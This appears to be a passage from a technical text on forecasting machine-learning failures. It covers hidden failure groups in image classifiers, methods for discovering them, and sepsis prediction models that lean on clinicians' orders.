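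## Finding unlabeled failure groups in image classifiers

The engineer in the camera example knows that condensation makes the detector fail. People who use an image classifier often don't know what makes it fail, even if the cause is visible in the images, because nobody has labeled it. They can search the classifier's errors for groups of similar images, or use a proxy that doesn't require knowing the cause, such as the classifier's confidence.

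### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature tends to fail on the cases that lack it. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. The test set splits each class equally between water and land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes:

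| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly, so training rewards recognizing water. When a waterbird appears in a forest, the background is evidence for the wrong class. The mismatched images therefore form a failure region, although the network may still classify some of them correctly when the bird provides stronger evidence than the background.

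After ordinary training, the network averaged 97.3% accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% in the worst group. That group is presumably the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training images and so hardly affect the average. The network classified almost every training image correctly, even in the rare groups, so the failure region appeared only on new images.

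Knowing the groups helps a great deal. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to reduce the error in its worst group, with a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy in that group rose to 84.6%. Training with the same penalty but without the group labels reduced it to 21.3%.

Each group is defined partly by the true class, which a forecaster doesn't know when making a forecast. The forecaster can see only the background and the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier is right about every landbird on land and 60% of the waterbirds on land. Then 0.6% of the land pictures it labels "landbird" show waterbirds under the training set's mix of groups, and 10.2% do under the test set's mix. The classifier's accuracy within each group is the same in both cases, so this is a latent shift, and a forecast fitted to the training mix would be too low for the test mix by a factor of 16.

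The missing feature can also be part of the object. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, searched for visual features whose absence is associated with errors in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One was the buckle on a purse. The classifier failed on 42% of the purses that scored low on this feature. Going by the paper's other figures, it failed on 21% of the remaining purses.

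### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Much of the concern about such groups in medicine goes back to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, by the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. They used the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subsets of cases that may affect a model's performance. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor, and a model that performs well on average can still perform poorly on one of them.

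Their examples include the pneumothorax classifier described earlier, which they tested on a public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, and then labeled the drains in the test set. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. 80% of the cases had drains.

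Because the drain is a treatment, its presence on the X-ray is a proxy for having been treated. The tube is easy to see and usually goes with the label "pneumothorax", which makes it useful to a classifier that has to reproduce the labels. (Hospital risk scores can also depend on what clinicians have already done.)

If both groups share the same negative images, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the collapsed lungs. With drains in 80% of cases, the average is 0.91, so the published 0.87 probably comes from slightly different images or labels. In an emergency department where only 20% of collapsed lungs had a drain, the average would be 0.80, even though the classifier was no worse on either group.

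Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labeling the subtypes in advance. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Labeling in advance can find only the subtypes somebody has thought of, while reviewing errors depends on a person noticing the pattern.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models that process both images and text can also fail badly on particular findings. Its evaluation gives every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, because a performance difference between groups may otherwise reflect which diseases they have.

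### Searching for groups automatically

Most automatic methods follow the same steps. The usual point of comparison is Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022:

1. Embed the images. A pretrained network turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers. Domino uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.
2. Cluster the images by their embeddings and by how the classifier handled them. Domino uses the true label and the classifier's prediction, so that images in a cluster tend to look alike and to share the same kind of mistake.
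3. Describe each cluster. Because CLIP places text and images in the same space, Domino can retrieve the phrases closest to the cluster. A person can also look through the images.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, use a version of Domino without the true labels. It fits clusters s that make the data as likely as possible, where the likelihood of each image is

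Σ_s P(s) × P(embedding | s) × P(prediction | s)^γ

A larger γ gives the classifier's predictions more influence over the clusters, and a smaller one gives the embeddings more.

A cluster's error rate can be misleading if the method selected the images because the classifier got them wrong. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would suggest that the classifier always fails on such pictures. To use a group in a forecast, someone has to define it without reference to the errors and then measure its error rate on new images.

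### Recovering known groups

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's failure groups, so researchers usually test these methods on groups they already know about. The benchmark dcbench has 886 settings, each with a trained classifier and labeled groups on which the classifier does badly. Some groups come from a spurious correlation, some are rare in the training data, and some have incorrect labels.

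Yu and colleagues used dcbench to test a method based on what they call manifold compactness. They link each image to its nearest neighbors in the embedding, and count a group as compact if its members are mostly neighbors of one another. The method gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximizes

Σ_i w_i × loss_i + λ × Σ_i Σ_j w_i × w_j × q_ij

Here q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbors of image i, and 0 otherwise. The first term favors images the classifier does badly on, and the second favors images that resemble each other. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small.

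Each method ranked images by how typical they were of its group, and the table shows what percentage of the top ten belonged to the known group. Spotlight searches for dense regions of high loss, and PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's internal representation.

| Type of group | Spotlight | PlaneSpot | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
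| Spurious correlation | 32.3 | 26.1 | 36.2 | 47.4 |
| Rare in training | 28.7 | 18.1 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 43.2 | 29.4 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

The new method performed best on all three types, but for spurious correlations, more than half of its ten most typical images came from outside the known group. It also had the highest compactness scores, but this is weaker evidence because the method maximizes compactness.

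On real datasets, Yu and colleagues had to judge the groups by eye. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a hair-color classifier recognized 76.4% of blond people overall but 33.8% of those in the group the method found. The sampled images from that group all showed men. In a dataset of driving scenes, the method's groups for pedestrians and traffic lights both consisted of pictures taken at night. An object detector's average precision on pedestrians was 53.8 in the pedestrian group, compared with 71.4 overall.

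*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with a different kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model. This model first predicts concepts that a person can understand, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those concepts. CB-SLICE changes one predicted concept at a time to find which concepts most affect the model's answers on misclassified images. It then clusters those images by the model's scores for these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

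On Waterbirds, 78% or 83% of the typical images in CB-SLICE's clusters came from the matching known group, depending on how the researchers trained the concept model. Domino's shares for the same two models were 72% and 62%. Among all the images in each cluster, the shares were 70% and 76% for CB-SLICE and 17% and 24% for Domino.

We can learn little from these results about unlabeled causes, because the concept labels for Waterbirds included the background. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs concept labels complete enough to describe the failures. They also think its advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors. The clusters therefore contain no correctly classified images, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a forecaster who expected an error on every such image would usually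 be wrong.

The concepts did help explain the remaining 20%. In one cluster, the model mistook landbirds for medium-sized birds. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, as are all medium-sized birds pictured on a lake. The background was therefore only part of the cause.

### Groups in unlabeled images

A group is most useful for forecasting if it can include new images whose true class is unknown, so Bissoto and colleagues removed the labels from Domino. They fitted 15 clusters on one part of a dataset, assigned images from another part to those clusters, and only then used the labels to measure accuracy.

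One controlled test used chest X-rays with two added artifacts, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, both made more common among patients with the disease. Comparing images with and without the lines revealed a moderate difference in accuracy but missed a much larger one caused by the tags. The clusters captured the differences due to the tags without any artifact labels.

On unaltered chest X-rays, a classifier for enlarged hearts was around 90% accurate in most clusters but below 60% in some. Accuracy varied less across groups based on recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses. Some of this difference is expected, since the gap between the best and worst of 15 clusters tends to be larger by chance than the gap between two sexes.

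Their most extreme result was a cluster of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which accuracy was only 5%. The classifier must therefore have labeled at least about 680 of the 721 benign lesions malignant. The clustering used the classifier's predictions, with γ set to 50, and malignant lesions are very rare in this dataset. The cluster may therefore consist largely of false alarms, which a forecaster could have anticipated from a prediction of "malignant" alone. The lesions may also share visible features, because the clusters matched recorded features such as color and size fairly well.

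### Causes that leave no trace in the embedding

All these methods assume that the hidden attribute affects the embedding or the concept scores. If images with and without the attribute have the same distribution of embeddings, labels and predictions, the attribute will be about equally common in every cluster, however many images there are.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by clustering images according to the classifier's internal features. It worked well for collapsed lungs. 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, a classifier for abnormalities did much better on images with metal hardware (AUROC 0.98) than on images with degenerative disease (0.76), but clustering hardly separated the two groups. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the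 low-error cluster, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

Benchmarks probably make this problem look less serious than it is. Researchers can test only for attributes they have labeled or inserted, and these tend to be easy to see, like backgrounds and hospital tags. Plumb and colleagues created failure groups in simple pictures of colored shapes by mislabeling each group's images during training. The classifiers then got nearly every image in those groups wrong and nearly every other image right, so the groups were far more distinct than most real ones.

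A different representation of an image may reveal information that its embedding has lost. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* measures how much of each image's variation is coarse and how much is fine, and groups images with similar profiles. Differences in equipment or processing can change this profile even when a person sees nothing unusual. Images that don't belong to any group of at least ten form a group of outliers.

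The researchers trained classifiers for three conditions on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on three other datasets. In seven of the nine combinations of condition and dataset, AUROC was lower for the outliers than for the whole test set. For fluid around the lungs in one dataset, AUROC was 0.645 for the outliers and 0.835 overall. Groups based on age, sex or the direction of the X-ray ranged from 0.824 to 0.863. In the other two combinations, the classifier did better on the outliers, so an unusual profile isn't a reliable sign of failure. The researchers compared their method with two detectors of unusual inputs but not with clustering in an embedding, so the results don't show that embeddings miss these groups.

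### Groups on a new dataset

These evaluations don't test whether a group found in one dataset predicts failures in another. Bissoto and colleagues tested their clusters on new images from the same dataset. The spectral study used new datasets but searched for new groups in each one. A direct test would keep the groups found in the first dataset, assign images from the second to them, and compare the error rates.

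Results may be mixed because a group's error rate, like the failure rate for rain on the lens, depends on which cases the group contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species in the minority group while keeping the group's description the same. Worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most training methods, and by about 34.7% for one of them.

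A group can also be a proxy for another group. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that drains are not equally common in the two sexes. The performance difference was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not after the researchers balanced them. A forecast based on sex could therefore stop working at a hospital where men and women are equally likely to have a drain.

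### Confidence as a proxy for error

Most classifiers assign a probability to each class, and the highest of these is a proxy for whether the prediction is wrong. In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if that probability is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets with known spurious features. Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five, but on CelebA it reduced worst-group accuracy, because the classifier was more likely to be wrong there when it was more confident. On Waterbirds and a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

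This happens because a spurious feature can affect both confidence and error. A lake behind a landbird is evidence for the wrong class, and the stronger that evidence is, the more confident the classifier is in its mistake. Ranking predictions by confidence can therefore separate errors from correct predictions well over the whole dataset but put them in the wrong order within a failure region. In the same study, raising the confidence threshold improved accuracy in every group when the classifier started out about equally accurate in all of them, but training such a classifier required group labels.

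Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, analyze another limitation of confidence. A classifier's last layer receives a list of features for each image, 768 of them in the network they studied most closely, and confidence reduces these to one number. For any given image, a small change to the features alters confidence fastest along one direction and has almost no effect along any of the 767 perpendicular directions. Two images can therefore have the same confidence even if one has features typical of its predicted class and the other has strange ones.

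Most of the information that confidence ignores doesn't help predict errors, so Shin and Kim tested which parts do. When they used distance alone, measuring it from an image's predicted class instead of from the training images as a whole improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined distance with confidence, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already contained most of the same information. The variation that doesn't help separate the classes remained useful.

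Their detector, Canary, measures this variation without retraining the classifier:

1. Take the training images that the classifier got right and remove the 512 directions in which their features vary most. What is left of an image's features is its residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
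3. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, using correctly classified validation images. High values mean that the image is typical and the classifier is confident.
4. Combine them as w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r), with w chosen on ordinary validation images.

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 settings. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, minus the lowest value possible for a classifier of that accuracy. By this measure, Canary matched or beat confidence alone in 382 settings. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002, compared with 0.039 for the best competing method.

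The average gains were small, as these AUROCs for three of the networks show:

| Network | Confidence alone | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

The count of 382 also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Of the 385 settings, 375 are artificial corruptions (15 types at five strengths for each network), and ten use naturally difficult or unusual pictures. The gains were largest on the natural pictures and for networks whose confidence was already a poor guide. An engineer can check how good a guide a network's confidence is on ordinary validation images before deciding whether to add the detector.

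Canary can't detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. This might happen with a waterbird in a forest, if the network represents it much like a landbird. The distance and the confidence would then both indicate a safe prediction. Shin and Kim suggest adding signals from outside these features, such as measurements of the raw image.

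## Clinical risk scores that depend on clinicians' actions

Much of a hospital record shows what clinicians have already done, just as a chest drain on an X-ray shows that a doctor has already acted. A blood test appears in the record because somebody ordered it, usually for a reason. Although the patient's true condition is hidden, clinicians respond to the signs they can see, and their orders enter the record. A model can then predict illness from the clinicians' response.

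Suppose that 5% of patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Clinicians order a lactate test, which helps detect sepsis, for 70% of these patients and 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the risk of sepsis is 27% for patients with an order and 1.7% for those without one, before anyone has seen a result. The order alone predicts sepsis with an AUROC of 0.80.

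But a warning would be most useful for the 30% of sepsis cases in which nobody has ordered the test. The predictor gives these patients the same score as everyone else without an order, so its AUROC within that group is 0.5. The order would also become uninformative if the hospital began testing everyone on arrival, because the risk given an order would then be 5%, the same as the average.

### What test orders reveal

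Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well orders for 272 common laboratory tests predict survival, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether a patient had an order at all was significantly associated with survival three years later. Even a weak association can be significant with so many patients, so their comparison of order timing with test results is stronger evidence. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 tests they compared. A test ordered in the middle of the night, for example, may mean that a clinician was worried.

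Sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthetic services. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the anesthesiologists' health scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on almost seven times as many.

Filling in missing laboratory results doesn't necessarily hide the pattern of testing. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, one model estimated the missing values before a second model made predictions. The researchers acknowledge that the second model still had partial access to the pattern of testing.

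### Asthma and pneumonia

Treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a rule-based model learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk. The pattern was real, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that asthmatic patients received such rapid and aggressive treatment that their risk fell below that of the general population.

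Here the hidden variable is the treatment, and asthma is a proxy for it. The researchers had planned to treat low-risk patients as outpatients, which would have withheld the care that made asthmatic patients low-risk. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive treatment and 20% die without it, while 10% of other patients die. A model fitted to the hospital's records would correctly predict 5% for asthmatic patients, but 20% of them would die if they were sent home.

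Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. The asthma rule was easy to spot because people could read the rules. A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model suits insurers, who need to predict outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before it guides treatment. The model also predicted a lower risk for people with a history of chest pain or heart disease, perhaps for similar reasons.

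### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical records software, sells a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Version 1 used logistic regression, and its predictors included antibiotics. Clinicians order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so this predictor is partly a proxy for their suspicion.

Epic's training label also depended on clinicians, because it dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model could therefore do well on this label by predicting what clinicians would do, including when they would miss a case.

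Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The Michigan researchers found 0.63 when they used a definition of sepsis closer to those of US health agencies and removed scores from patients whose clinicians had intervened before the alert. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalizations in that evaluation. The model missed 67% of these cases, even though it sent alerts for 18% of hospitalizations.

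In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the timing of clinicians' actions mattered. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that a clinician might have recognized sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

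The table shows the results for three cut-off times. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
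| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 does not measure early warning, because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is better evidence that the model relied on clinicians' suspicions. AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 before the first blood culture order, which often reflects a strong suspicion of sepsis, but 0.61 before the first order for fluids.

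Any model would have had less data to use before treatment began, which explains part of the drop. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record when the first sign of treatment appeared, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, so reliance on orders may account for only about 0.06 of that drop.

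Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, so a longer period gave more chances of a high score. For sepsis patients, the period ended at the first relevant order. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them may have had longer periods, which would lower the AUROC of both models. The figure of 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that patients with sepsis usually had lower scores than other patients at the same point in their stay.

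Studies disagree about how alerts affect treatment. In a single-center study reported by The Hospitalist, alerts often came after clinicians had begun ordering antibiotics. But ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose physicians received alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in the hospital. An alert that repeats one clinician's suspicion may still help if it prompts someone to act.

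### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own historical data. The researchers also calculated AUROC using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, which they took as the time of clinician recognition.

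| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinician recognition | Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

AUROC fell by only 1 to 3 points when the researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had recognized sepsis. The new version therefore seems to give real early warning, but staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

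The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A higher AUROC can also come with a smaller share of correct alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters analyzed at MetroHealth and 6.4% of those in Oregon.

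The new version also depends on how quickly clinicians order and process blood tests. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The AUROCs therefore leave out many patients for whom the model could give no reliable warning.

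### Why the second version did better

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same encounters. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. This comparison is fairer than one between the new results and Kamran and colleagues' 0.47, which came from different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

Epic changed several things about its sepsis model at once, so any improvement may not be due solely to the removal of antibiotics as an input. It replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which can represent more complicated relationships. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that it also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that Epic began to recommend training on each hospital's own data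 and was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

Version 2 of the sepsis model relies less on proxies for clinicians' suspicions, but it does not remove them all. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 still uses medication administration and procedures.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86, well within the range for the four tuned models, so tuning may not be the main reason for the improvement, although the hospitals were different.

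Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 when they evaluated individual predictions instead of each patient's highest score. The tuned models in Wong and colleagues' study had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours. Tuning could explain this gap, but so could the way Tuttle and colleagues calculated AUROC. They calculated it separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. With this method, a model's AUROC doesn't improve if it gives higher scores early in the stay, when most cases of sepsis occur.

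Tuttle and colleagues also explain how using each patient's highest score can make a model look more accurate than it is. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. This is the reverse of the possible bias in Kamran and colleagues' study, which covered only inpatients. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, AUROC for individual predictions fell to 0.53.

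The same bias could affect comparisons between hospitals. In Wong and colleagues' study, the median number of scores per patient was 93 at Michigan, 83 in Oregon, 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth, and the hospitals' AUROCs ranked in the opposite order. But the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth was just as large for individual predictions over four hours (0.75 against 0.86), so the use of maximum scores doesn't fully explain it. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in the hospital and when patients are more complex. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* similarly reports that version 1 may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

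To isolate the effect of the proxies, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same patients and labels, once with clinicians' orders as inputs and once without. They could then compare the two versions using only scores from before clinicians recognized the condition.

### Definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at one Massachusetts health system, using three definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 is the basis for hospital quality reporting in the US, and the Adult Sepsis Event is for public health surveillance. The third, Sepsis-3, was the model's training label.

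| Definition | Events that can mark the start of sepsis | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture, antibiotics or organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing the definition of sepsis within one health system altered AUROC by 9 points, almost as much as it varied across Wong and colleagues' four health systems. The choice of patients mattered more. Under Sepsis-3, AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis, so the score could easily rank them below the others.

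The definition of sepsis also affects tests of whether a model depends on clinicians' orders. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, AUROC did not drop under Sepsis-3. But their version of Sepsis-3 used a culture or antibiotics to mark the start of sepsis, and they had already excluded scores after that point, so the restriction removed few more scores. AUROC fell slightly under SEP-1, which doesn't use these orders to date the start of sepsis.

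When Sepsis-3 defines the outcome, lactate orders are a better test because they aren't part of the definition. Keeping only scores from before the first lactate order reduced AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision improved, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients, so the change in patients may explain some of the drop. In Wong and colleagues' study, the same restriction reduced AUROC by no more than 2 points at any of the four health systems. It is therefore unclear from these two studies how much version 2 relies on lactate orders.

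Sepsis-3 also creates a problem that no cut-off time can solve. A patient counts as a case only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis goes unrecognized count as healthy. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and clinicians recognize 80. If a model flags 60 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20, its measured sensitivity is 75% but its true sensitivity is 65%. The 5 patients whom only the model flagged count as false alarms.

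Alerts can also prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can create the labels that seem to confirm the alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after version 2 was introduced. In the studies by Dutta and by Tuttle, clinicians didn't see version 2's scores, and its AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 were similar to those at the four health systems. This effect is therefore unlikely to explain most of version 2's performance.

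### Changes in testing practice

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses "clinical presence" for the pattern of contact between patients and clinicians that determines what enters the record. Let X be the patient's true measurements, O the set of tests that clinicians perform, and E the time since the last contact. In a clinical presence shift, P(O, E) changes while P(X) and P(Y | X, O, E) stay the same. This changes the distribution of the recorded measurements X* and can change P(Y | X*), even though the patients are no different. The hospital that begins to test everyone for lactate is an example.

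A natural precaution would be to train models without information about testing patterns. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this on 31,692 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict later survival. Patients admitted at weekends who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar patients admitted on weekdays. They trained each type of model once on weekday patients and once on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on weekend patients and compared their C-indexes. The C-index is similar to AUROC but applies to survival times.

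The average difference was 0.016 for a neural network that ignored testing patterns and 0.011 for one that used them as features. The paper's own method, which also trains the network to predict which tests will happen next and when, had a difference of 0.011 as well. A simpler model that used the latest results had a difference of 0.015, or 0.017 when it also used the number of tests.

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring testing patterns makes models less transportable, but the standard deviations were 0.009 to 0.012, about twice the largest of these gaps between methods. The measure is also an absolute difference, so chance alone makes it positive. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that dropping the testing patterns does harm, though it also gives no reason to think that dropping them would help. The difference between weekdays and weekends at a single hospital may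 also be much smaller than the difference between countries.

### Changes in the link between hospital and outcome

A model trained on records from several hospitals can also learn to recognize the hospital. For example, an abbreviation common in one hospital's notes may become a proxy for that hospital's death rate. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study what happens when the relation between the source of a record, Z, and the outcome changes, which they call provenance shift. For features X⊥ that don't depend on the outcome, they write the prediction as

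P(Y | X⊥) = Σ_z P(Y | z) × P(z | X⊥)

This has the same form as the failure forecast from the moisture alarm, with the hospital in place of condensation. But a latent shift leaves the outcome rate at each value of the hidden cause unchanged, whereas a provenance shift changes the rate at each hospital, P(Y | z), so bridge functions fitted to the old rates would give wrong results.

One example is a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. In the training data, one site contributed only notes chosen because they were likely to mention substance abuse. If that site later sends all its notes, the model will overestimate how many of them mention it.

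Tan and colleagues simulated an extreme version. Half of all cases had the outcome, but in the training data the rate was 80% in one source and 20% in the other. The main test swapped these rates. A classifier that relied only on the source would have been 80% accurate before the swap and 20% after.

They tested 18 training methods. The table shows accuracy in the worst group after the reversal. Each group combines one source with one outcome. Two of the datasets are clinical, and the third is online hate speech.

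| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Repeating examples from rare groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Discarding examples from common groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The two simple methods at the bottom work by making the source and the outcome unrelated in the training data. They did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods on all three datasets, but accuracy in the worst group for mortality stayed below 50%.

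Accuracy before the shift did not predict accuracy afterward well, but the size of the shift did. When Tan and colleagues varied the ratio between the two sources' outcome rates, its logarithm explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Calculating that ratio requires some outcomes from the new environment, and rebalancing requires a record of which source each training example came from. Tan and colleagues note that if the source is hidden and has no proxy, nobody can identify a change in its relation to the outcome.

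## Forecasting the errors of language models

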